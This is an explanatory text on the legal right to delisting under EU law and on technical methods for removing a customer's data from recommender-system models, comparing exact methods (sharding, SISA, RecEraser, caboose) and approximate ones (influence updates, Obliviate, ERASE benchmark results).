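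The court held that a search engine may have to remove a link from the results for a person's name even if the page stays online and is lawful. This can include links to accurate information that is no longer relevant. Google had argued that removal requests should go to the website's publisher, who is responsible for the page and can make it inaccessible. The court rejected this because a search for a name lets anyone assemble a profile of that person from pages that would otherwise be hard to connect, so the search engine itself interferes with privacy. Websites also copy one another easily, and some publishers are outside the reach of EU law. The search engine's operator must still weigh the person's right to removal against the public's interest in the information, which depends partly on the person's role in public life.

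This kind of removal, called delisting, filters pairs of a query and a page, much as Ana's rule filters pairs of a customer and a product. The page disappears from searches that contain the person's name but can still appear in other searches. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, explains in *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) that the data stay in the search engine's index and cache. Search engines have to erase them completely only in exceptional cases. The board's example is a search engine that ignores robots.txt, the file a website's owner can use to ask search engines to keep out.

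The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the law the court had applied, made these requests easier to win. The search engine now has to show compelling grounds for keeping the link, whereas previously the person objecting had to show compelling grounds. EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026) gives the example of a company directory that still lists someone who left ten years ago. A search engine should delist the page, but may refuse a request from a senior official who wants to hide a recent corruption scandal.

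The latest figures in Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* run from May 2014 to 16 February 2025.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests | 1,728,375 |
| Web addresses in those requests | 6,809,234 |
| Addresses delisted | 3,028,798 |
| Addresses Google declined to delist | 2,876,931 |

Google delisted 51.3% of the addresses it had decided on. About 900,000 more were awaiting a decision or further information, so delisted addresses made up 44% of all those requested. Google received about 178,000 requests in the last 52 weeks of the series, up from 119,000 in the same period five years earlier.

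Most of the work is deciding which results to suppress. Google says its staff review every request by hand, which at the latest rate means almost 500 a day. In one case they delisted 12 pages about nationalist lyrics on the flyer for a fraternity event in Austria, because the person involved was a student at the time and not politically active. In another they kept 11 pages about a Bulgarian politician's allegedly illegal professional practice. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, an earlier analysis of the requests, found that 1,000 requesters, or 0.2% of the total, had submitted 16% of the addresses. Many of these requesters were law firms and reputation management services.

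Delisting also depends on where the search takes place. Google removes the link from all its European versions and uses location data to hide it from anyone searching in the requester's country. People searching from outside Europe can still find it.

### Finding delisted links by their absence

Because a delisted page disappears only from searches for certain names, comparing searches can reveal who requested the delisting. Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*. Google had told websites which of their pages it had delisted, but not who had made the requests. By December 2015, the BBC, the Telegraph, the Daily Mail and the Guardian had republished 283 of these links for transparency.

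The researchers extracted the names from each article, about two on average, and searched Google's British site for each name together with the headline. A search that specific should return the article near the top, so if the article was missing, the name in that search was the requester's. This identified 80 requesters, who accounted for 103 of the 283 articles (36%). The researchers think the requester was probably not named in the text of the other 180. As a check, they repeated the searches on google.com, which did not yet apply European delistings, and the missing article appeared every time.

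They then looked for delisted articles whose delisting nobody had made public. They collected 85,123 articles containing words related to crime and investigations from the website of the Spanish newspaper El Mundo, then narrowed these to 4,164 articles and 6,410 pairs of a name and an article. They searched for every pair and found two delisted articles, along with the people who had probably requested the delisting. Both articles appeared in searches for the headline alone and disappeared when the researchers added the name.

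Xue and colleagues conjectured that such a search could find 30% to 40% of all delisted media links in the European Union. They extrapolated from the 36% found in Britain, where they already knew that every article had been delisted. The El Mundo test can't confirm the estimate, because nobody outside Google knows how many of the 4,164 articles had been delisted. Searching whole newspapers would also require getting around Google's limits on automated queries. The researchers thought that someone with modest resources could do this by renting a network of hijacked computers.

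Requesters who were found didn't always attract more attention. Of the 22 requesters for whom Google published search trends, 10 attracted more searches in the two months after the newspapers republished the links and 12 attracted fewer. But the newspapers had printed only the links, and Xue and colleagues expect that publishing the names would have a much stronger effect.

Google could prevent the comparison by hiding a delisted page from every search, but this would block too much. If an article reports the arrest of two people and a court later acquits one of them, hiding the article completely would also protect the other. Hiding it might not keep the request secret either, because someone who found the article on the newspaper's own site could notice that no search returned it. The EDPB advises search engines not to tell websites routinely about delistings. Following that advice would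 make lists like the one from Britain harder to compile, but it would not have prevented the El Mundo search, which started from the newspaper's public archive.

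## Removing training data by retraining all or part of the model

If Ana wants her wine purchases removed and not just hidden, the shop can delete the records in minutes, but it must also replace the model with one that those records did not influence.

### What exact unlearning means

Chance plays a part in training. The program usually starts from random numbers and reads the log in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. The shop therefore can't aim for the one model it would have had without Ana's purchases, because there are many. Exact unlearning compares probabilities instead. Let D be all the training data, F the forget set, R the retain set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. In the definition that Lubitzsch and colleagues use in *ERASE*, U is exact if, for every set T of possible models,

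P(U(A(D), R, F) ∈ T) = P(A(R) ∈ T)

Training on the full log and then unlearning Ana's wine must produce each possible model with the same probability as training on a log that never contained the wine.

The definition describes a procedure, so nobody can confirm that a model meets it by inspecting the finished model alone. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that the same data can produce models with different parameters, and that different data can produce the same parameters. A customer who wants proof has to examine the shop's procedure and check that the shop followed it.

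### Starting again

The simplest exact procedure is to delete the records and train a new model from scratch. This meets the definition automatically but can take a long time. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendation Unlearning*, timed it on MovieLens-10M, a set of ten million film ratings. Retraining took just under five hours for a simple matrix model and more than 17 days for LightGCN, a neural network that blends each user's embedding with those of the items the user chose.

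Such figures depend heavily on the hardware and the code. Chen and colleagues used an old graphics card and needed 18 hours to train LightGCN on 1.56 million Yelp interactions. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation*, used a newer card and trained it on a dataset of the same name and size in 22 minutes. An operator that already retrains on a schedule can include a deletion in the next run without extra training, so faster exact methods matter for deletions that can't wait until then.

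### One model per shard

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), reduces the work of retraining by limiting how much of the system each record can affect. Ana's shop would first divide its log at random into, say, ten equal parts, called shards, and train a separate model on each, with no information shared between models. To make a recommendation, the shop runs all ten and averages their scores. If Ana deletes a purchase, only one model was trained on it, so the shop retrains that model on the rest of its shard and keeps the other nine.

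Slicing saves a little more retraining time. The shop feeds each shard to its model in steps, adding a slice of data each time and saving a copy of the model before the next slice. If Ana's purchase is in the eighth slice, retraining can start from the copy saved after the seventh. But the later steps take the longest because they train on the most data. With R slices, retraining after a deletion from a random slice still takes on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the shard's training time, or 70% with ten slices.

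Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on classification, where a model chooses a label for each example. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder task with 1,000 kinds of image, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. The share of images with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points.

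### What twenty deletions cost

The saving shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. A given shard escapes one random deletion with probability 1 − 1/S, where S is the number of shards, and escapes K independent deletions with probability (1 − 1/S)ᴷ. So the expected number of shards to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ)

With ten shards and 20 deletions, this gives 10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 8.8.

| Deletions in one batch | Shards to retrain, out of 10 | Shards to retrain, out of 100 |
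|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 26.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 63.4 |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed-up disappears once there are about three times as many deletions as shards, which fits the row for 30 deletions. Handling deletions one by one takes more work, because twenty separate retrainings on a tenth of the data add up to two full retrainings. A shop that promises immediate deletion could therefore do more work with shards than if it retrained the whole model once for all the deletions together.

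A single customer's request can also require many deletions. If Ana has bought wine 12 times and the shop assigned each purchase to a shard at random, deleting her data would affect about seven of the ten shards. Keeping each customer's purchases in one shard avoids this. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping the data of people who are likely to request deletion into the same small shards, though they warn that this could make predictions less fair if those people belong to groups that the model already disadvantages.

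The expected rate of requests was low, about one for every million records, based on Google's experience with delisting. That is weak evidence of how many requests a shop would receive, because asking Google to remove a link to an old news story has little in common with deleting a purchase. Even at that rate, a shop with 100 million purchases would receive 100 requests, enough to affect all ten shards if it handled them together.

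### Why splitting hurts recommendations, and what RecEraser changed

Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion, but each model then learns from less data. This especially hurts collaborative filtering, which depends on links between purchases. Suppose 100 customers bought both a frying pan and a corkscrew. If the shop assigns purchases to ten shards at random, each customer's two purchases have a one in ten chance of landing in the same shard, so only about ten of the 100 links survive, roughly one per shard. Keeping each customer's purchases in one shard preserves all 100 links, but each model still gets only about ten.

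Chen and colleagues designed RecEraser to keep more of these links. It first trains a simple model on the whole log to get an embedding for every user and item. It then picks a random starting point for each shard and assigns the closest data first until the shard is full. Shards have a size limit because a huge one would be slow to retrain. RecEraser then moves each starting point to the average of its shard and repeats the assignment. Grouping similar user-item pairs generally worked better than grouping similar users or similar items.

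RecEraser also replaces SISA's plain average with a small network that learns how much weight to give each shard's embeddings for a particular user or item. A shard model that has learned a lot about Ana can then count for more in her recommendations. Because this network trains on the whole log, the shop has to retrain both it and the affected shard model after every deletion.

The table gives results with ten shards. BPR trains a matrix model to score chosen items above others. The last two columns show NDCG for the top ten items as a share of the NDCG achieved by full retraining.

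| Data and model | Full retraining | RecEraser, one deletion | Quality kept by SISA | Quality kept by RecEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, BPR | 400 min | 52 min | 53% | 82% |
| Yelp, LightGCN | 1,090 min | 86 min | 61% | 89% |
| MovieLens-10M, BPR | 3,250 min | 320 min | 88% | 94% |
| MovieLens-10M, LightGCN | 25,330 min | 940 min | 64% | 95% |

RecEraser was 27 times as fast as full retraining in the last row, more than ten shards alone can explain. Chen and colleagues ended each training run when its results stopped improving, and the small shards probably reached that point after fewer passes through the data. The loss of quality was largest on Yelp, where users have tried a much smaller share of the items. RecEraser would have met Lubitzsch and colleagues' later requirement of 95% of retrained quality in one of the nine combinations of data and model that Chen and colleagues tested.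 The loss of quality affects every customer from the first day, including those who never delete anything.

### UltraRE and the limits of "exact"

*UltraRE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) simplifies RecEraser. When a shard fills up, RecEraser sends the remaining data to shards where they fit badly. By the paper's measure of how close together the data in a shard are, RecEraser's shards were looser than random ones. UltraRE instead assigns all the data at once, minimizing the total distance between the data and their shards while giving each shard equal capacity, a problem known as optimal transport. It also replaces the weighting network with logistic regression, a much simpler model.

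UltraRE improved recommendation quality only slightly, by about 1.3% over RecEraser on average. With LightGCN on a million film ratings, NDCG was 0.394 for SISA, 0.417 for RecEraser, 0.424 for UltraRE and 0.444 for full retraining. With another model on the same ratings, RecEraser barely beat SISA, 0.397 to 0.396.

Li and colleagues also reported that sharding cut total running time by 85% on average, but they trained all ten shard models at the same time. An operator with enough machines can retrain that quickly however many shards a batch of removals touches. It still has to pay for the computing, and removing 5% of users, as in one of their tests, would touch practically every shard.

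*Recommendation Unlearning via Matrix Correction* (2023) classes RecEraser as exact, and Li and colleagues say the same of UltraRE. Neither quite meets the strict definition, which requires that deleted data have no remaining influence. Both form their shards using embeddings trained on the whole log and don't re-form them after a deletion, so Ana's wine still affects which data each model receives. UltraRE also keeps its old combining weights, which were fitted to data that included the wine. Bourtoule and colleagues had advised against fitting the combination to training data for this reason. The remaining influence is probably tiny.

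According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee holds only when people decide what to delete without regard to the published models. Ana's request doesn't meet this condition, since she complained because of what the model showed her. If customers tend to leave when a random split of the data serves them badly, the split that remains will suit the customers who stay unusually well, and retraining from scratch with a new split would not reproduce that. The paper offers a variant that draws each shard independently and has guarantees for such requests too.

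### Tests with larger batches

Recent experiments confirm the shard calculation's prediction. In *Obliviate*, Prakash, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed interactions that had been added for 20% of users. RecEraser took 1,181 seconds to unlearn them from a LightGCN model trained on a million film ratings, while training from scratch took 1,121 seconds. Zhao and colleagues deleted 5% of items at random, and both SISA and RecEraser were slower than full retraining in eight of nine combinations of data and model. In one combination, full retraining took 20 minutes, SISA nearly four hours and RecEraser more than four. Ten small training jobs can take longer than one large job because each small job has its own fixed overhead and may leave much of the graphics card idle.

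Both groups were promoting their own faster methods, and deletions this large put sharding at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues timed the deletion of single interactions, the most favourable case for sharding. Sharding is useful between these extremes, when a few urgent deletions arrive between scheduled retrainings. Researchers are still developing it for newer systems. *Exact and Efficient Unlearning for Large Language Model-based Recommendation* (2024) trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters for a language model, on each shard, so deleting data requires retraining only the adapter for its shard.

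### Models that can subtract a purchase

Some models need no retraining because they consist of sums. If a shop stores the sum and count of a product's ratings, it can remove one rating exactly by subtracting it from the sum and lowering the count by one. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Cao and Yang introduced machine unlearning in this form, in which the model is computed from a small set of sums over the data.

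Neighbourhood-based recommenders come close to this. To recommend something to Ana, they find the customers whose purchases most resemble hers and suggest what those customers bought. Schelter, Ariannezhad and de Rijke (2023), in *Forget Me Now*, built an index called caboose that can delete purchases from such a system. It stores the purchases, the length of each customer's purchase list treated as a vector, and the k most similar customers for everyone, along with their similarities. If the data record only whether someone bought a product, the usual measure, cosine similarity, is

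similarity = (products both bought) / √(products Ana bought × products the other bought)

Suppose Ana has bought wine, a pan, a kettle and a toaster, and deletes the wine.

| Customer | Purchases | Similarity to Ana before | Similarity to Ana after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Wine, pan, beer, gin | 2/√16 = 0.50 | 1/√12 = 0.29 |
| Carla | Pan, kettle | 2/√8 = 0.71 | 2/√6 = 0.82 |
| Dev | Running shoes | 0 | 0 |

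Carla never bought wine, but her similarity to Ana rises because the two products they share now make up more of Ana's list. Dev shares nothing with Ana, so the program can skip him. In a large shop, most customers have no products in common with Ana, which is the main reason the update is fast.

The program then corrects the stored lists of the customers it can't ignore. If Ana is on Ben's list and remains similar enough to stay there, it updates only her similarity score. If she wasn't on Carla's list but is now similar enough, it adds her and drops the weakest entry. If Ana falls below the last place on a full list, the update is slow, because the index doesn't store who came next and the program has to rebuild the list. Schelter and colleagues found that this rarely happens.

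The shop gets the same index as it would by rebuilding everything without the purchase. Schelter and colleagues deleted 500 random interactions from each of five datasets. In the largest, with a million users and 256.8 million interactions, half the deletions took at most 317 milliseconds and 90% took at most 550. The median was below 100 milliseconds on each of the other four. Deleting was usually about 10,000 times as fast as rebuilding.

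Schelter and colleagues also tested a request like Ana's on Instacart grocery data, with three models that predict a customer's next basket. About a third of the customers who had bought alcohol had some in their top ten recommendations. After the system unlearned those purchases, between 97.9% and 99.7% of these customers, depending on the model, no longer had alcohol in their top ten. Deletion worked much better here than in the Amazon tests, probably because grocery models rely heavily on what each customer has bought before. Schelter and colleagues attribute the failures to the purchases that remained in the customers' histories, which included food that people often buy with alcohol.

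Prakash and colleagues object that exact methods of this kind suit only certain models and cope poorly with frequent deletions. The second objection seems less serious for caboose, which could process about 270,000 deletions a day even on the largest dataset, handling them one after another at 317 milliseconds each. The restriction to certain models is harder to overcome, although Xu and colleagues developed an exact method for matrix completion that also avoids full retraining.

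### Why deep models offer no such shortcut

The corkscrew from the first section shows why subtracting a purchase's update fails when a model learns step by step. Its embedding started at (0, 0), and Ana's purchase moved it by (2, 1). Suppose Ben then buys one too, and the customers' embeddings stay fixed. Ana's purchase has already raised his score for the corkscrew to 4, so the training program corrects an error of 6 instead of 10 and moves the embedding by 0.1 × 6 × (1, 2) = (0.6, 1.2), to (2.6, 2.2).

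If the shop now subtracts Ana's step, the embedding becomes (0.6, 1.2). But if Ana had never bought the corkscrew, Ben's purchase would have moved the embedding from (0, 0) to (1, 2). Subtraction removes the step that Ana's purchase caused directly, but not its effect on Ben's step.

Training a deep network takes millions of steps, and each depends on all the earlier ones. Bourtoule and colleagues add that programs choose small batches of data at random, parallel computing can change the order of the steps, and training can settle on any of many good solutions. They knew of no efficient way to calculate what one record contributed to the final parameters. An operator can restore the exact model it had before training on a record only if it saved a copy, and it must then repeat all the later training without that record.

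## Removing training data by estimating its effect

An operator cannot retrace the millions of training steps that followed Ana's purchase, but it can estimate where training would have ended without that purchase. Several methods calculate this from the finished model and move the parameters there in one step or a few. This is approximate unlearning, because the result is only meant to come close to a retrained model. In *ERASE*, Lubitzsch and colleagues define closeness with two numbers, ε and δ. In the notation of the exact definition, U must satisfy, for every set T of possible models,

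P(A(R) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(U(A(D), R, F) ∈ T) + δ

and the same inequality must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. If both numbers are zero, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Most methods come without a proof of any such bound, so researchers test them against a retrained reference.

### Where the parameters should move

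Training searches for the parameters that minimize the loss, the model's total error on the training data. At the minimum, the gradient (the slope of the loss for each parameter) is zero. The loss is a sum over all the records, and so is the gradient. If the forget set contributes g to the gradient, the retain set must therefore contribute −g. Deleting the forget set leaves only −g, so the parameters are no longer at the minimum.

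How far they should move depends on the curvature H, the rate at which the slope changes as the parameters move. A move of Δ changes the slope by about HΔ. The new lowest point is where −g + HΔ = 0, which gives the influence update:

Δ = H⁻¹g

For example, a model with one parameter θ might have the loss ½(θ − x)² for each number x. With the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the total loss is lowest at the mean, 4. The slope for each number is θ − x, so at 4 the slopes are 3, 2, 1 and −6, which add up to zero. To delete 10, the update divides its slope, g = −6, by the total curvature, H. Each number adds 1 to the curvature, so H is 4 and the estimate moves by −6/4, from 4 to 2.5. The mean of the remaining numbers is 2, which the update would reach exactly if H included only their curvature, because −6/3 = −2.

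Prakash and colleagues print a minus in front of H⁻¹g in their theorem, although their proof gives a plus, and Zhao and colleagues print the same minus. With a minus, deleting 10 would move the estimate the wrong way, from 4 to 5.5, closer to the deleted number.

Methods for large models often use the curvature of all the data, assuming that the deleted records contribute little to it. This works badly for an item with few buyers. For example, only Ana and Ben bought the corkscrew. Their embeddings are fixed at (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the target for each purchase is 10. If the loss is half the squared error plus a small penalty on large embeddings (0.05 times the squared length), Ana's score for the corkscrew is 9.9 once training converges. Retraining without her purchase would lower it to 7.8. The influence update also gives 7.8 if it uses the curvature that remains after the deletion, but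 it gives 9.8 with the full curvature. The model fits Ana's purchase almost perfectly, so g is tiny, and the update is large only when it uses the much lower remaining curvature.

Estimates for deep recommenders have further errors. The derivation assumes that training reached the lowest point of the loss and that the loss is bowl-shaped around it. Prakash and colleagues assume a bowl shape only near the trained model, but by their analysis the error can still grow with the square of the distance a deletion moves the parameters, so doubling the distance can quadruple the error.

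### Working without the full curvature

For a model with many parameters, H is a table with a row and a column for each of them. The shop with 70 million parameters would need about 5 quadrillion entries, or 20 petabytes at four bytes each. Programs therefore avoid building the table. One technique, conjugate gradient, solves HΔ = g by improving a guess repeatedly, and needs only the product of H with a list of numbers, which software can compute directly. Another adds up a series:

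H⁻¹ = c × [1 + (1 − cH) + (1 − cH)² + …]

With H = 4 and c = 0.2, the series is 0.2 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …), which approaches the correct 0.25. With c = 1, the terms are 1, −3, 9, −27, …, and the sum diverges. GIF, a method for recommenders built on graph networks, uses this series. Lubitzsch and colleagues found that GIF diverged more often than most other methods.

SCIF, short for selective and collaborative influence function, reduces computation by updating only selected parameters. It replaces the deleted record's loss with that of a modified version and adds the losses of some retained records, so that the update also accounts for data that remain. Lubitzsch and colleagues' implementation updates the user embeddings in collaborative filtering models. In common models that take a sequence of clicks as input, it updates a selection such as the item embeddings and final layers, or all parameters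 if no selection was defined for the model. The selection limits what the method can remove. If the shop updates only Ana's embedding, the corkscrew's embedding still reflects her purchase, and Ben's score for the corkscrew does not change.

User embeddings can also reveal gender, race or age. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LEGO* that these attributes are not in the training data, so even full retraining doesn't remove them. Their method adjusts the embeddings so that they carry as little information as possible about the attribute being removed while staying close to their old values.

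Zhao and colleagues limit the calculation to interactions near the deleted ones, such as other purchases by the same customer or of the same product. With LightGCN on a million film ratings, this cut the time from 46 seconds to 0.63. They also tested an existing method that takes a single influence step without this restriction. It was as fast, but its NDCG was only 17% of the retrained model's on the film ratings. On Yelp, its NDCG was slightly higher than the retrained model's.

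Zhao and colleagues' method aims to push deleted items down the ranking, and it can push them further than retraining would. On the film ratings, retraining lowered deleted items by the equivalent of a drop from 10th place to about 160th, while their method lowered them by the equivalent of a drop from 10th to about 265th. Ana would probably be glad of the difference, but an honest seller whose blender appeared in a spam campaign would lose sales.

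### Obliviate

Prakash and colleagues replace the curvature with numbers already computed during training. Adam, a widely used method for setting the size of each training step, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient. Obliviate divides each parameter's component of g by the square root of that average. This takes almost no extra computing, but it ignores how parameters affect one another, and the square root of an average squared gradient is not a curvature.

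The example with four numbers shows the second problem. At 4, the square root of the average squared slope is 3.5, so the estimate moves by −6/3.5, or −1.7, to 2.3, close to the correct value of 2. If all four numbers are twice as large, the correct move doubles from −2 to −4, but the estimated move is still −1.7. Prakash and colleagues assume that the root is proportional to the curvature, in which case a suitable step size can correct the difference.

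Obliviate then compresses the changes. For 6,040 users with embeddings of 100 numbers each, the full table of changes has 604,000 entries. Obliviate approximates it as the product of two narrow tables with 24,560 entries in total. It adds this low-rank correction to the old parameters, which stay frozen, so an operator can reverse the unlearning. Prakash and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it is a drawback for a customer who wants her data out of the model, because the operator still has the old parameters unless it merges the correction into them and deletes the originals.

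The last stage repairs recommendation quality by training only the correction, for 110 to 250 steps. This training pushes each deleted item below an item that the user never chose. It also keeps the scores for a sample of retained interactions close to those of the original model. Since the original model learned from the deleted data, matching its scores may bring back some of that data's influence.

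Prakash and colleagues tested unlearning by giving 20% of users extra interactions with items that the model predicted they would not like. The additions equalled 80% of each user's real history. They trained a model on everything and then unlearned the additions. They avoided deleting real interactions because the test data may still include similar choices as correct answers, so even a perfectly retrained model can score worse after the deletion. Successfully unlearning implausible additions should instead improve the recommendations.

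This makes the scores easier to interpret, but the test resembles accidental clicks or a stranger using Ana's account more than her request. She did buy the wine, and her pans and kettles still make it a likely purchase. A method that pushes every deleted item below one she never chose is right for an implausible purchase, but goes beyond unlearning for a plausible one.

| Data and model | NDCG before | After Obliviate | Retrained | Share of gap closed | Time, Obliviate | Time, retraining |
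|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings, BPR | 0.320 | 0.328 | 0.340 | 38% | 20 s | 534 s |
| Film ratings, LightGCN | 0.358 | 0.362 | 0.388 | 13% | 24 s | 1,182 s |
| Amazon fashion, BPR | 0.0090 | 0.0097 | 0.0103 | 54% | 14 s | 89 s |
| Amazon fashion, LightGCN | 0.0086 | 0.0089 | 0.0103 | 18% | 17 s | 135 s |
| Yelp, BPR | 0.0224 | 0.0230 | 0.0251 | 22% | 41 s | 896 s |
| Yelp, LightGCN | 0.0328 | 0.0337 | 0.0364 | 25% | 57 s | 1,984 s |

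Obliviate was 7 to 49 times as fast as retraining, but in five of the six combinations it left more than half of the damage. The repair seems to matter more than the influence estimate. With BPR on the film ratings, NDCG for the top 20 rose by 0.0074 with the full method, by 0.0046 without the influence estimate and by 0.0019 without the repair.

Prakash and colleagues also measured how often a deleted item ranked below a randomly chosen item that the user had never picked. On Yelp the share rose from under 1% to between 72% and 80%. On the other two datasets it reached 35% to 39%, so the deleted item still ranked higher in most comparisons. They don't report the share for the retrained model, but it should be well above half, since the deleted items were ones they had added and chosen for being unappealing.

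### Climbing the loss

Gradient-ascent methods add a small multiple of g to the parameters at each step, which moves them up the slope of the loss on the deleted data, whereas training moves them down it. In the example with four numbers, steps of a tenth of the slope take the estimate from 4 to 3.4, 2.7 and then 2.0, which is the right answer. But a fourth step takes it to 1.2, and the steps keep getting longer because the slope steepens as the estimate moves away from 10. The influence update uses the curvature to set where it stops, and gradient ascent has no equivalent. Training on the other three numbers at the same time makes the estimate settle, but if all four numbers have equal weight, it settles at −2 instead of 2.

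Recommendation Reverse Learning (RRL) reverses the usual training goal for rankings by training the model to score a deleted item below one the user never chose. It adjusts the scores less as the gap between them grows. It also penalises changes to parameters that matter for the rest of the data. Zhao and colleagues object that identifying those parameters requires a pass over the whole dataset for every request. In Prakash and colleagues' tests, RRL was slightly faster than Obliviate but closed at most 18% of the quality gap.

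### One method, three results

IFRU, another influence method, estimates both the direct and indirect effects of a deletion. In a graph network such as LightGCN, for example, deleting a purchase also changes the embeddings of neighbouring customers and products. Prakash and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and *Explain, Then Forget* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) all tested IFRU with LightGCN on the same million film ratings.

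| Tested by | Data removed | Time, IFRU | Time, retraining | NDCG as a share of retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Additions for 20% of users | 43 s | 1,672 s | 92% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5% of items | 61 s | 47 s | 102% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1% of interactions | 91 s | 4,209 s | 83% |

Three groups compared IFRU with a method of their own. In their tests, IFRU was either about 40 times as fast as retraining or slower than it, partly because the deletions differed and partly because the groups took different amounts of time to retrain. SCIF did worse than IFRU in Zhang and colleagues' test, with 64% of the retrained model's NDCG, and it kept 46% on Netflix ratings with BPR.

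In Zhang and colleagues' method, the company that hosts the model estimates how much each past purchase supports each recommendation, and the shop lowers the scores that depend on a deleted purchase. This overrides the model's output without changing its parameters, so the model keeps whatever it learned from the purchase. The researchers tested forgetting with an attack meant to detect whether a record was in the training data. The attack failed against their method, but it also failed when they lowered scores at random, which reduced ranking quality (NDCG) by about a fifth. The attack's failure can therefore reflect a damaged ranking rather than successful forgetting.

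### ERASE: small requests, one after another

Lubitzsch and colleagues built *ERASE* to compare methods under the same conditions. It covers collaborative filtering, predicting the next click in a visit and predicting the next shopping basket. They used nine models and nine datasets, which ranged from 800,000 to 1.3 billion interactions. They tested seven approximate algorithms and left out sharding because the computation it needs depends on the size of the training data.

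| Algorithm | Made for | How it changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| SCIF | Recommenders | Influence update of chosen parameters |
| GIF | Graph networks | Influence update of embeddings close to the deleted data |
| CEU | Graph networks | Influence update, with random noise to support a guarantee |
| IDEA | Graph networks | Update from the difference between the old and new loss, with noise |
| Fanchuan | Any network | Flattens the predictions for deleted data, then alternates between separating them from retained data and retraining on a sample |
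| Kookmin | Any network | Resets a small share of the parameters, then retrains on a sample |
| Seif | Any network | Adds noise to the parameters, then retrains on a sample |

The last three methods were among the top entries in a 2023 unlearning competition, where each had to handle a single large deletion. In *ERASE* they had to process a series of requests, with each request starting from the model produced by the previous one. Sensitive purchases, removed user by user, made up 0.01% of the interactions, and spam made up 1%. The researchers repeated the experiments with five random seeds, which took more than 13,000 GPU hours.

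The main comparison has ten tests, each using the best model for one dataset and one type of request. For sensitive items, the score compares the share of requesting users who still see such an item in their top 20 with the share after retraining. For spam, the score is the relative difference in NDCG from retraining. In seven of the ten tests, at least one algorithm came within one percentage point (sensitive items) or 1% (spam) of retraining, or did better.

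Some of these successes came from models that no longer made useful recommendations. On the book data, the model produced by IDEA showed sensitive items to 14 percentage points fewer users than the retrained model did, but its NDCG fell to zero, compared with 0.041 for the retrained model. A model that recommends books almost at random will miss some of the sensitive ones too. If an algorithm must also keep at least 95% of the retrained model's NDCG to succeed, at least one algorithm succeeds in five tests instead of seven.

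No algorithm worked in every test. GIF diverged in four of the six tests where it could run, and IDEA in three. Seif's noise accumulated from one request to the next faster than the retraining could repair it. On a large set of shopping clicks, Seif's NDCG was 99.9% lower than the retrained model's.

Lubitzsch and colleagues call SCIF the most consistent of the seven methods. It never diverged, and its scores varied least. The table gives its results in the ten tests. The speed-up compares the time to handle one request, or one batch of spam, with the time for one full retraining.

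| Data and model | Users still shown a sensitive item, retrained | Users still shown one, SCIF | NDCG as a share of retrained | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunnhumby, Sets2Sets | 0% | 0% | 45% | 5,000 |
| Instacart, DNNTSP | 37% | 82% | 94% | 70,000 |
| 30music, SR-GNN | 3% | 12% | 98% | 1,100 |
| Amazon books, SR-GNN | 78% | 83% | 5% | 4,000 |
| MovieLens, BPR | 0.1% | 1% | 91% | 900 |
| Amazon food, SGL | 50% | 46% | 168% | 400 |
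| Dunnhumby spam, Sets2Sets | – | – | 105% | 200 |
| TaFeng spam, DNNTSP | – | – | 99% | 700 |
| RSC15 spam, SR-GNN | – | – | 100% | 1,200 |
| NowP spam, NARM | – | – | 95% | 10 |

SCIF did well with spam, though it needed over two hours per batch on NowP, the largest dataset. It was much less dependable with sensitive items. On the Instacart grocery data, 82% of the users who had asked for a deletion still saw a sensitive item, 45 percentage points more than after retraining. The other algorithms that finished this test also did much worse than retraining. On the book data, SCIF's score was consistent, but the model kept only a twentieth of its ranking quality.

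We can learn little about forgetting from the 168% for Amazon food, because the retrained reference was weaker than it could have been. Lubitzsch and colleagues limited every training run to one day and suggest that retraining from scratch sometimes ran out of time, whereas unlearning starts from a finished model and trains it further. This explanation fits the graph models on MovieLens, where retraining took 22 to 23 hours, but not the food data, where retraining took about four hours with the same model. Training on the food data must have stopped for some other reason.

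### The standard for use in practice

Lubitzsch and colleagues consider an unlearning algorithm ready for use if it is at least 1,000 times as fast as retraining and comes within about 1% of retraining's effectiveness. They based the speed requirement on their interviews with companies. At that speed, if retraining takes a day, unlearning would take just under a minute and a half.

Nine of the 58 possible combinations of algorithm and test meet this standard on the published averages. Only four of those also keep 95% of the retrained model's NDCG: Kookmin for sensitive items in the Dunnhumby and food data, IDEA for spam in TaFeng, and SCIF for spam in RSC15. Obliviate would fall far short on speed because it is at best 49 times as fast as retraining, although its models took minutes rather than hours to retrain, which leaves less time to save.

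Lubitzsch and colleagues suggest that operators choose an algorithm for each case, because different algorithms succeed in different tests. An operator would have to retrain at least once to find out which algorithm works for its model and data, but it could do this before any requests arrive. The choice should also depend on the number of requests, since some algorithms work for the first few and then degrade.

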